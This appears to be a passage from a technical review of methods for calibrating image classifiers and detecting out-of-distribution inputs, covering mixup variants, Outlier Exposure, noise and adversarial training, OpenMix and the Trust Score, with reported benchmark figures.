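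*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, another study from 2020, suggests training each network in an ensemble with a different type of augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images. It reports better calibration and accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

### Removing fine detail from training images

Zhang and colleagues propose a newer type of augmentation that removes fine detail from some training images. They argue that shifts such as a change of weather or camera mostly affect fine patterns, and that networks rely on these patterns as shortcuts. A network that recognises a vehicle by its shape should cope better with a noisy image than one that relies on texture.

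Frequency-aware Gradient Rectification (FGR) filters images much as JPEG compression does. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of patterns, from a flat patch to fine stripes. It then divides each weight by a number from a table, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and multiplies it by the same number. If the number is 40, a weight of 130 becomes 120, but a weight of 12 becomes zero and its pattern disappears. Fine patterns usually have small weights and large divisors, so they disappear first.

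Filtering makes networks underconfident on familiar images. FGR therefore keeps track of two gradients, which show how a small change in the network's weights would affect a loss. One gradient, g, belongs to the main training loss on the mixture of filtered and unfiltered images. The other, c, belongs to a calibration loss on unfiltered images only. If the two conflict, meaning that g · c is negative, FGR replaces g with

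g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) c

This removes the part of the training step that would worsen calibration. For example, if g is (3, −1) and c is (0, 1), the new gradient is (3, 0). Zhang and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind does not increase the calibration loss on the unfiltered training images, but their proof does not cover shifted images.

The experiments suggest that filtering and the gradient correction are both needed. On CIFAR-10, filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.5% on familiar images and 9.8% on corrupted ones. The gradient correction alone gave 2.2% and 18.6%. Together they gave 0.7% and 6.8%, and training took 18% longer than usual.

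FGR's advantage over older methods is sometimes small. On Camelyon17, it had an ECE of 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for mixup. FGR also uses a loss function called dual focal loss, which gives less weight to examples where the correct class is far ahead of its nearest rival. In a test with a pre-trained transformer, this loss alone reduced the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 5.5% to 2.6%. The full method, which adds filtering and gradient correction, reached 2.8%, so those additions did not help in that case.

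Larger shifts between training and test data remain difficult. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on three of the four visual styles in the Office-Home image dataset and tested them on the fourth. Accuracy was about 34% with both ordinary training and FGR. FGR reduced the ECE from 36.5% to 20.4%, which still left a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Why mixup can hide outliers

Mixup can make outliers harder to detect even when it lowers confidence on them, because it may lower confidence on familiar images just as much.

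In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that mixup often made networks worse at detecting outliers. They tested two network designs trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with three sets of outliers for each. Mixup lowered the AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The largest drop, from 96.0% to 87.5%, was for a CIFAR-10 network tested on pictures of house numbers. However, mixup raised the same network's accuracy on corrupted images from 76.6% to 81.7%.

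Their explanation is that a network trained with mixup almost never sees an unblended image. When the two images in a pair belong to different classes, the label is soft, so the network learns to spread its probability across classes for every image.

Pinto and colleagues note that this contradicts the results of Thulasidasan and colleagues. The amount of blending probably does not explain the difference, because both groups used moderate values of α for mixup, but the datasets, networks and outliers differed. Pinto and colleagues' evidence is broader, since the earlier study tested outliers with only one network and one training set. But their evidence does not include random noise, on which mixup showed its largest gain.

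RegMixup fixes the problem by training on both the original image and the blend:

loss = CE(original image, hard label) + η CE(blend, soft label)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and η sets the weight of the blends. A value of 1 works well in practice. Training on the original images makes the network confident on familiar inputs. It also allows much stronger blending, with α at 10 or 20, so most blends are about half one image and half the other. These blends look unlike anything in the training data, and the network learns to give them low confidence.

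RegMixup had a higher AUROC than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons. On the house numbers, the AUROC rose only slightly in one comparison, from 96.0% to 96.7%, but for a CIFAR-100 network it rose from 79.7% to 89.3%. On ImageNet the benefit was small. The AUROC on a set of difficult outliers rose from 56.0% to 57.1%, which is still close to guessing. Training with RegMixup took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

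### Pre-trained models with higher accuracy and worse detection

Many people download pre-trained networks, so they inherit whatever augmentation the developers used. Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), studied the models in torchvision, a widely used library. For many models, the library's second version (v2) is more accurate than its first (v1) but worse at detecting outliers. From v1 to v2 of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 80.9%, while the AUROC for outlier detection fell from 83.0% to 72.8%. The share of outliers that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images rose from 53% to 85%.

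These figures use the largest logit instead of confidence as the detection score, but Pinto and colleagues found a similar loss using a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities.

The developers of torchvision had changed several things between the versions, so Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one change at a time. Mixup reduced the AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0%, and label smoothing also caused a large drop. Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the image, and TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation, had little effect. Both of these augmentation methods keep the label hard. Longer training and other technical changes also made little difference.

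Soft labels push the largest logit up less during training, so it ends up lower. This would not affect detection if the logit fell by the same proportion on all images, but Xiong and colleagues found that it fell by a larger proportion on familiar images than on outliers. Suppose the largest logit is 10 on a familiar image and 8 on an outlier. If soft labels reduce these by 30% and 10%, they become 7 and 7.2, and the outlier now scores as more familiar than the familiar image.

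The damage was mostly in the last layer. When the score was instead the distance to similar training images in feature space, the AUROC for ResNet-50 was 80.6% for v1 and 79.9% for v2. This suggested a repair that takes little computation, called AugDelete, which retrains only the last layer, without mixup or label smoothing. For the v2 ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC from 72.8% to 83.1%, about the same as v1, while accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%. Retraining on 20% to 30% of the training images was enough to get the full benefit. However, 63% of the outliers still passed the threshold, compared with 53% for v1.

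AugRevise is for training a network from scratch. It keeps Random Erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and trains on both original and blended images, as RegMixup does. It also adds a loss that keeps the logits lower on blends than on original images. This loss is lowest when the sum of the exponentials of the blend's logits equals the same sum for the original image multiplied by λ or 1 − λ, whichever is larger. For a half-and-half blend, the target is half the original's sum. After training, AugRevise retrains the last layer with AugDelete.

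On the 200 ImageNet classes, AugRevise reached an AUROC of 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the v1 recipe and 82.8% for v2. Its accuracy was 87.7%, higher than that of either recipe. Adding label smoothing back reduced the AUROC to 87.2%.

### How this fits with earlier benchmark results

These findings appear to conflict with earlier evidence that augmentation helps with outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark, tests nearly 40 detection methods and their combinations on ImageNet. According to Xiong and colleagues, its results fit the pattern that more accurate models generally detect outliers better. They also cite evidence that AugMix and RandAugment, which applies random image operations, improve both accuracy and detection.

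Differences in labels can explain most of this conflict. AugMix and RandAugment keep labels hard, while the v2 models combine hard-label methods with mixup and label smoothing, which soften labels. A more accurate model can therefore be better or worse at detection, depending on how its developers improved accuracy.

Hard labels do not guarantee an improvement, however. In Pinto and colleagues' CIFAR tests, AugMix raised the AUROC in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, it fell from 96.0% to 91.3%. Xiong and colleagues' comparison on the OpenOOD benchmark also shows no consistent advantage for AugMix:

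| Training | Score | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, 200 ImageNet classes | AUROC, full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest logit | 80.4% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| AugMix | Confidence | 78.3% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| RegMixup | Confidence | 79.9% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| AugRevise | Confidence | 82.5% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| AugRevise | Largest logit | 83.7% | 87.9% | 84.8% |

The AugMix and RegMixup rows use a different score from the ordinary training row, so the table cannot show exactly how much augmentation contributed. AugRevise can be compared directly with ordinary training when both use the largest logit as the score, and it was better by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. On full ImageNet, 49% of the outliers still passed the threshold.

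## Does training on noise and unrelated data lower confidence on new kinds of input?

Outlier training adds inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as random noise or unrelated photographs, rather than altering familiar examples as Mixup and AugMix do. It penalises the network for being confident about these added inputs, which can greatly lower confidence on new kinds of outliers. But the benefit depends on which outliers the network trains on, and is often small for outliers that resemble the known classes. Outlier training can also make a network worse at detecting its own errors on familiar inputs.

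The methods share a loss with two parts:

loss = CE(real input, label) + λ × penalty(outlier)

CE is the usual cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The most common penalty is the cross-entropy between an even spread over the K classes and the network's probabilities:

penalty = −(ln p_1 + … + ln p_K) / K

With ten classes, the penalty is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets a probability of 0.1. It rises to 3.54 if one class gets 0.82 and the others get 0.02 each. Each training step pushes the logit of class k in proportion to 1/K − p_k, so here it pushes the leading logit down in proportion to 0.72 and each of the others up in proportion to 0.08.

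The penalty applies only to the outliers used in training, so confidence on other unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network generalises.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

In 2018, Hein and colleagues proposed two methods that need no extra dataset. One of them, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), trains on equal numbers of real images and noise images. To make the noise, the researchers shuffled the pixels of training images or drew every pixel at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. The penalty on noise images is the logarithm of the largest predicted probability, which is lowest when all classes have equal probability.

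Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) looks for noise that the network is confident about. It starts from a noise image, changes the pixels in 40 small steps to raise the network's confidence, and then applies the penalty to the altered image. No pixel may move more than 0.3 from its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the altered images still look like noise to a person.

The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the worst-case noise, the researchers used 200 steps in the test and 40 in training, so the test was harder.

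| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

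Neither CEDA nor ACET reduced confidence on familiar images or raised the share of wrong answers. Both sharply lowered confidence on house numbers, which were not in the training data. At a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of house numbers accepted fell from 78% to 15% with CEDA and 12% with ACET. But confidence barely changed on the other three sets of photographs.

Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce on images similar in structure to the training data. This fits the evidence that overlapping features cause most of the missed outliers among colour photographs. A network can learn to recognise noise without learning how a cat differs from an animal it doesn't know.

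Training on noise lowered confidence more when the outliers looked nothing like the known classes. For a network trained on house numbers, average confidence on photographs of classrooms fell from 0.722 to 0.364 with CEDA and to 0.148 with ACET. For a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 0.821 to 0.787 with CEDA and to 0.752 with ACET.

CEDA's effect is narrow. It gave the lowest possible confidence on ordinary noise, but small worst-case changes to that noise brought confidence back up to 0.985. ACET prevented this by training on such changes.

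The theorem about ReLU networks still applies to ACET, but in the scaling test, noise usually had to be magnified more to reach 99.9% confidence with ACET. The last two columns show how many of the magnified images still got more than 95% confidence after capping.

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% after capping, ordinary | Above 95% after capping, ACET |
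|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-100, ACET did not raise the factor, but it removed the overconfidence once the pixel values were back in the valid range. The training noise also lay within that range, so the penalty worked only there. This may be enough for images, but not for inputs without fixed limits, such as laboratory results.

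### Large collections of unrelated data

Outlier Exposure replaces the noise with real data. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers of small images on pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing any that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. They used ImageNet pictures from about 22,000 classes for classifiers of larger images, and sentences from Wikipedia for text classifiers.

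They briefly trained already-trained networks further with the two-part loss, for ten passes through the data in most of the image experiments. They then tested each network on eight to ten sets of outliers that it had not trained on, using the same settings for all. This is stricter than some earlier work, which tuned the method separately for each kind of test outlier.

| Training data | Average AUROC, ordinary | Average AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
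|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (types of question) | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Some of the test outliers were very different from the ones in training. Training the house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers also made it better at detecting emojis. Outlier Exposure therefore does more than teach a classifier to recognise the outliers used in training.

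The averages combine very different results, though. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the AUROC of the CIFAR-100 classifier rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The scene classifier's AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1% on photographs of 69 kinds of scene it was not trained on. These outliers are similar to the training data, and ordinary confidence was already poor at detecting them.

Other near outliers became much easier to detect. The AUROC of the Tiny ImageNet classifier on pictures from other ImageNet classes rose from 72.8% to 97.9%. The training outliers also came from ImageNet, though from different classes, so the network may have learned to recognise something about how ImageNet was put together as well as what the pictures show.

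Training on photographs did not fully solve the problem of noise either. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, it raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 33.7% to 76.5%, but on images whose pixels randomly took one of two extreme values, the AUROC rose only from 62.0% to 65.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues also used the penalty itself as the detection score, because it takes into account all the class probabilities and not only the largest. This raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise to 97.1%.

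These experiments used networks from 2018 or earlier. Pearce and colleagues' pre-trained networks already separated very different datasets almost perfectly by confidence alone, so outliers that resemble the training data are a better test of whether outlier training is still worth the effort.

### Calibration when half the inputs are outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the confidence values became more accurate. They mixed equal numbers of familiar inputs and outliers and counted every prediction for an outlier as wrong. They first applied temperature scaling, fitted on familiar data, to the networks with and without Outlier Exposure. With Outlier Exposure, the root-mean-square calibration error fell from 22.3% to 4.8% for the house-number classifier, from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100.

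Confidence p cannot fall below 1/K, so the researchers also rescaled it:

rescaled confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With ten classes, this turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.55 into 0.5, and leaves 1 unchanged. Together with Outlier Exposure, it reduced the error to 6.7% for CIFAR-10 and 3.0% for house numbers.

This improves the level of confidence, but the size of the improvement depends on the mixture of familiar inputs and outliers. In a system where one input in a hundred is an outlier, calibration on familiar inputs would matter much more. The rescaling also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so it can worsen the calibration of an underconfident network. The test did not include shifted inputs.

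### Which outliers work?

Hendrycks and colleagues first made outliers by adding noise to training images, but the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. This agrees with CEDA's results on CIFAR-100, classrooms and ImageNet, but not with its large gain on house numbers. The noise also differed, because Hein and colleagues used pure noise with no picture underneath.

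Variety seems to matter more than quantity. A CIFAR-100 classifier that used CIFAR-10 as its outliers hardly improved. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most outliers with few false alarms, was 78.5% with 10 classes of outliers, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. Using 50,000 images from the much larger web collection gave nearly the full benefit.

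Outliers that are too easy to recognise can also be a problem. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the researchers processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training data. Without this processing, the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues. When the researchers gave more weight to the outliers that the network found hardest, it detected the hardest test outliers better but noise slightly worse.

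Training on poorly chosen outliers can do harm. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with different sets of outliers. An evidential network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities, and training on outliers teaches it to make that distribution wide when it has little evidence. Corbière detected outliers using mutual information, which measures this width.

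| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 82.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 78.5% |

The test outliers were probably Tiny ImageNet pictures, since the AUROC without outlier training matches the one Corbière reports for that dataset elsewhere in the thesis. Training on CIFAR-100 as outliers raised the AUROC by 12 points, while training on house numbers lowered it by 2. Only CIFAR-100 seemed to make the network produce little evidence on outliers it had not trained on. Corbière suggests that CIFAR-100 works well because its images were collected in the same way as those of CIFAR-10.

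This makes it harder to judge how well outlier training would work in practice. A hospital can collect outliers, but it does not know which future inputs they need to resemble. Good benchmark results may be partly due to a chance similarity between the training and test outliers.

### Generated outliers

If no suitable outliers are available, a second network can generate them. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that makes images with a discriminator trained to distinguish them from real ones. Normally the generator learns to produce images that could pass for training data. Lee and colleagues added a term to its training objective that also favours images on which the classifier spreads its probability evenly. These two aims conflict,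 so the generator compromises by producing images near the edge of the training data. The classifier trains at the same time and learns to give these images low confidence.

Lee and colleagues expected low confidence at the edge of the training data to carry over to everything beyond it. They found that their method detected outliers better than training on some real outlier datasets did.

Hendrycks and colleagues came to a different conclusion with more varied outliers. They used Lee and colleagues' published code but tested a single classifier on every set of test outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned a new one for each set. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 88.1% with ordinary training, 89.6% with the GAN and 97.2% after they added Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%. Both findings can be true, since generated outliers may well work better than a narrow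 set of real ones, such as house numbers, but worse than a large and varied set. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the GANs could not reliably produce text or larger images.

The generator can also attack the classifier directly. In TrustGAN, a method by du Mas des Bourboux (2022), in *TrustGAN*, it learns to make images that the classifier is confident about, and the classifier learns to give them low confidence. Training repeats three steps:

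1. Train the generator to raise the classifier's confidence. Two further terms in its loss encourage varied images and varied predictions, so that it does not keep using the same trick.
2. Train the classifier to spread its probability evenly on the generated images.
3. Train the classifier on real images with their labels.

In about a tenth of cases, the classifier trains on images from an earlier version of the generator so that it stays resistant to old attacks. The generator is smaller than the classifier because one that is too powerful could stop the classifier from learning its main task.

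Like ACET, TrustGAN trains on images chosen to raise confidence, but it doesn't require them to stay close to a noise image. Confidence here is rescaled so that equal probabilities for all classes count as zero. For a digit classifier, TrustGAN lowered most confidence values for clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures to near zero, and accuracy on digits was about the same after longer training. In one example, an ordinary network classified a photograph of a pangolin as a 5 with 81% confidence, and with TrustGAN the confidence fell to 0.4%. This evidence is fairly weak, because clothing and animals are easy to distinguish from digits, and du Mas des Bourboux shows the results as histograms without an AUROC.

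Other methods generate virtual outliers in feature space rather than as images. They fit a distribution to the final features of each known class, draw points from its sparse outer regions, and train the classifier to treat these points as outliers. This should help with extrapolation but is less likely to help with feature overlap, because a point in feature space contains none of the image details that the network missed. Images from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image step by step, pass through the whole network, so training on them could in principle reduce feature overlap too.

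### Lowering confidence along a perturbation

Adversarial training protects a network against small changes designed to cause errors. Each training step searches for a change to the image that makes the network misclassify it, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label with high confidence. The network learns to resist changes up to a chosen size ε, but larger changes or changes of another kind often still cause errors.

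Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), proposed by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trains the network to become less confident as the change grows. The label of an altered image is a mixture of the correct class and an even spread:

target = w × (correct class) + (1 − w) × (1/K for every class)

w = (1 − size of change / ε)^ρ

The size of a change is the largest amount by which any pixel differs from the original, and w is zero for changes of size ε or more. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes w fall steeply as the change grows. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 for a change of size ε/10, and 0.10 for a change of size ε/2. The other half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their usual labels, so the network stays confident on these.

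A label that spreads probability evenly across the classes is easier to extend to new inputs than a confident one, because a network can sensibly give it to everything farther from the training examples. In a test on handwritten digits, Stutz and colleagues gradually turned a 2 into a 7. Their network's confidence fell quickly and stayed low between the two digits, while a network with ordinary adversarial training was confident throughout.

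CCAT also avoids a contradiction in ordinary adversarial training, which requires high confidence in two classes at the same point when training images from those classes are less than ε apart. Stutz and colleagues prove for an example with two such points that ordinary adversarial training must misclassify one of them. CCAT can classify both correctly if w is small enough at that distance.

To test the method, they rejected every input with confidence below a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified ordinary images. They used seven types of attack to search for high-confidence errors and kept the most successful result for each image. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Results after the first row are for images that passed the threshold, except those for altered noise, which give the share that passed.

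| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, unaltered images, no threshold | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Wrong answers, attacks as large as in training | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Wrong answers, attacks twice as large | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Wrong answers, attacks that limit the total change instead of the change per pixel | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
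| Noise altered to raise confidence, share accepted | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answers, corrupted images | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

CCAT does not train on noise, but the network rejected all the altered noise, so low confidence near the training images did carry over to inputs far from them. Networks trained with CCAT on handwritten digits or house numbers also accepted none of it.

CCAT's low confidence did not carry over to every new kind of input. On CIFAR-10, attacks twice as large as those in training succeeded almost as often against CCAT as against ordinary adversarial training. On house numbers, CCAT gave 53% wrong answers, compared with 88% for ordinary adversarial training. The lower error on corrupted images is encouraging, but it depends partly on how many of these images the network rejected. If it rejected many that it had classified correctly, its confidence fell too far.

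Stutz and colleagues did not test photographs of unknown classes in these comparisons, so CCAT might have the same weakness as ACET, which worked well on noise but made no difference on CIFAR-100 images.

### Outlier training and errors on familiar data

A network with low confidence on outliers should ideally also have low confidence when it misclassifies a familiar image. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that Outlier Exposure tends to make these misclassifications harder to detect. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 300,000 unrelated images as outliers, and set a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. With Outlier Exposure, the share of errors that also passed the threshold rose in all six comparisons. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it rose from 30% to 39%.

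Outlier Exposure had a smaller effect on AUROC. For the same network, AUROC was 93.1% with and without it, so the harm was limited to part of the ranking. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet's AUROC fell from 88.5% to 86.4%.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at the network's features. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between the centres of different classes. Outlier Exposure reduced this ratio, meaning each class formed a tighter cluster relative to the space between clusters. This leaves more room for outliers, which makes them easier to detect. But a misclassified image usually lies in or near the cluster of the wrong class. If that cluster is very tight, the network loses information about which images were difficult, and errors look more like correct predictions. Outlier Exposure also lowered confidence on correct predictions,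 which made them harder to separate from errors.

The proposed remedy, OpenMix, changes both the labels and the outliers. It adds a reject class to the K known classes, so the network no longer has to spread an outlier's probability over classes such as cat and dog. It also blends each outlier with an image from a known class, as in mixup. If the blend is 60% cat and 40% unrelated photograph, its label is 0.6 cat and 0.4 reject. At test time, the network chooses only among the known classes, and its confidence is the largest of their probabilities.

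The blends fill the regions around the known classes, where ordinary training provides few examples and errors are more likely. The table shows the WideResNet's results on both tasks. The last column is an average over six sets of outliers.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Errors that pass the threshold | AUROC, errors | AUROC, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 38.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
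| OpenMix | 22.1% | 94.8% | 96.9% |

OpenMix also raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, with an AUROC for errors of 89.1% compared with 88.5% for ordinary training.

The two changes work best together. For a different network, a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 90.1% with ordinary training and 91.2% with the reject class alone. Blending alone, with an even spread in place of the reject class, reduced it to 87.1%, while the full method raised it to 92.1%. Gaussian noise was also useful as the outlier in these blends, but real images worked better.

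RegMixup improved the detection of outliers but not of the network's own errors. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, its AUROC for detecting errors was slightly below that of ordinary training in five of six comparisons. However, networks trained with it were more accurate in all six, so there were fewer errors to detect.

OpenMix kept its advantage on shifted inputs. On CIFAR-10 images at the most severe corruption level, it raised the ResNet110's average AUROC for detecting errors from 73.3% to 80.4%. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors, so these figures do not show whether average confidence fell in line with accuracy.

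Zhu and colleagues present OpenMix as a single method for detecting both errors and outliers, but Outlier Exposure detected outliers better with every network they tested. The difference was largest with ResNet110. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, 40% of outliers passed with OpenMix and 5% with Outlier Exposure, compared with 52% for ordinary training.

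## How does a separate trust score judge a prediction?

Most trust scores assess a prediction by comparing the input with the training data. Others come from a second network that learns to predict the classifier's errors. Most can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it, but they usually need its training data. Each kind of score misses certain kinds of errors.

### The Trust Score

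Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that measures how much closer an input is to the predicted class than to any other. They called it the Trust Score. It takes four steps:

1. For each training point, find the smallest ball around it that contains k training points of its own class. A large ball means that the point lies in a sparse area.
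2. Drop a fraction α of the points in each class, starting with those that have the largest balls.
3. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining point of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining point of any other class.
4. Divide the distances:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with class A between 0 and 1 and class B between 4 and 5. An input at 2 is 1 away from A and 2 away from B. The score is 2/1 = 2 if the classifier predicts A and 1/2 = 0.5 if it predicts B.

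The second step protects the score against stray examples. Without it, a training point at 2.2 mislabelled as B would put the input at 2 only 0.2 away from class B, and the score for predicting A would fall from 2 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation on the training data, but found the results were not very sensitive to either.

A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, would then have used the same remaining points to choose a different class. The Trust Score therefore checks the prediction against a second classifier. It can rank predictions, but it has no upper limit and is not a probability, so a doctor cannot tell from a score of 2 alone how likely the prediction is to be right.

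### What a high score guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved a theorem that compares the classifier with the best possible one, the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the class with the highest true probability for the given input.

The theorem assumes that there is a margin γ such that, if a point's distance to the dense part of one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the dense part of another, the closer class is more probable. If γ is 0.2 and there is enough training data, a score clearly below 0.8 means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a score clearly above 1.25 means that it agrees. The theorem does not cover scores between these values. The exact thresholds also include an allowance for errors in estimating the dense regions, and this allowance shrinks as the training data grow.

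A prediction can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of patients with a certain set of test results have one disease and 40% have another, the best classifier names the first disease and is wrong for 40% of them. Jiang and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification, but the score can identify an unreasonable decision.

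The amount of data needed can also be very large. One term in the bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of training points and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Halving this term takes 4^d times as much data, which is 16 times as much for d = 2 and about a million times for d = 10. However, d can be much smaller than the number of features, which reduces the amount of data needed. Photographs, for example, have thousands of pixel values, but most combinations of them look like noise and never occur in practice.

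### Inputs far from all the training data

An input at 101 on the same line is 100 away from the nearest other class and 96 away from B, so if the classifier calls it B, the score is 100/96 = 1.04. An input at 2.53, roughly midway between the classes, also scores 1.04 if the classifier calls it B.

This happens with any training data. The argument does not come from Jiang and colleagues' paper, but it needs only the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let D be the largest distance between any two training points, d_pred the distance from the input to the predicted class, and d_other the distance to the nearest other class. One way to reach another class is to go to the nearest point of the predicted class and continue from there, which adds at most D. So d_other is at most d_pred + D. By the same reasoning, d_pred is at most d_other + D. The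 two distances therefore differ by at most D, and dividing by d_pred gives

|Trust Score − 1| ≤ D / d_pred

As the input moves away, d_pred grows and D stays the same, so the score approaches 1. In the example, D is 5 and d_pred is 96, so the score must be within 0.052 of 1.

The Trust Score therefore cannot distinguish a remote input from one midway between two classes. Plain distance to the nearest class can, because it is 1.47 for the input at 2.53 and 96 for the input at 101. The theorem does not help with remote inputs either, because with γ = 0.2, any input more than 5D from the predicted class scores between 0.8 and 1.25, a range the theorem does not cover.

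The Trust Score still works better here than softmax confidence, which in a ReLU network approaches its maximum of 1 far from the training data. If most correct predictions on familiar inputs score above 2, a threshold of 2 will reject the remote input. But a remote input will score higher than any familiar input that lies much closer to another class than to the predicted one. The ranking can therefore be wrong, since an outlier is always misclassified and some of those familiar predictions may be right.

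### Results on tables and images

Jiang and colleagues first tested the Trust Score on five small tabular datasets, each with a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. They ranked the test predictions by score and checked what share of the highest-ranked were right and what share of the lowest-ranked were wrong. The Trust Score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence. It also did better than a similar ratio that ignores the classifier's prediction and compares the closest class with the second closest.

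The researchers trained a network on a small dataset of digits for longer and longer. The Trust Score outperformed confidence each time, but its advantage shrank as the network improved.

On larger image datasets, the Trust Score gave little or no improvement. The networks were 99.1% accurate on handwritten digits, 95.5% on house numbers, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues measured distances between the networks' logits or between the preceding layer's features, and also tried compressing those features to 20 numbers. These choices made little difference. They describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

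High accuracy cannot explain that result, since the CIFAR-100 network made the most errors and left the most room for improvement. One possible reason is that the score uses features from the same network whose predictions it checks. If the network mistakes a wolf for a dog, the wolf's features may lie among those of the training dogs, and its nearest neighbours will then match the wrong prediction.

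Features from another source might avoid this. *Trust Scores applied to MNIST*, a tutorial for the Alibi software library, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The autoencoder reduces each digit from 784 pixels to 64 numbers, and the Trust Score uses distances between the compressed digits. The score typically ranked correct predictions better than the classifier's confidence did. But the classifier was very simple and 88.6% accurate, so the Trust Score may again have helped because the classifier was weak.

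Jiang and colleagues suggest using the score to monitor a deployed classifier and detect when its inputs have shifted, but they did not test this. All of their test inputs came from the same source as the training data, so the experiments cover only error detection on familiar inputs.

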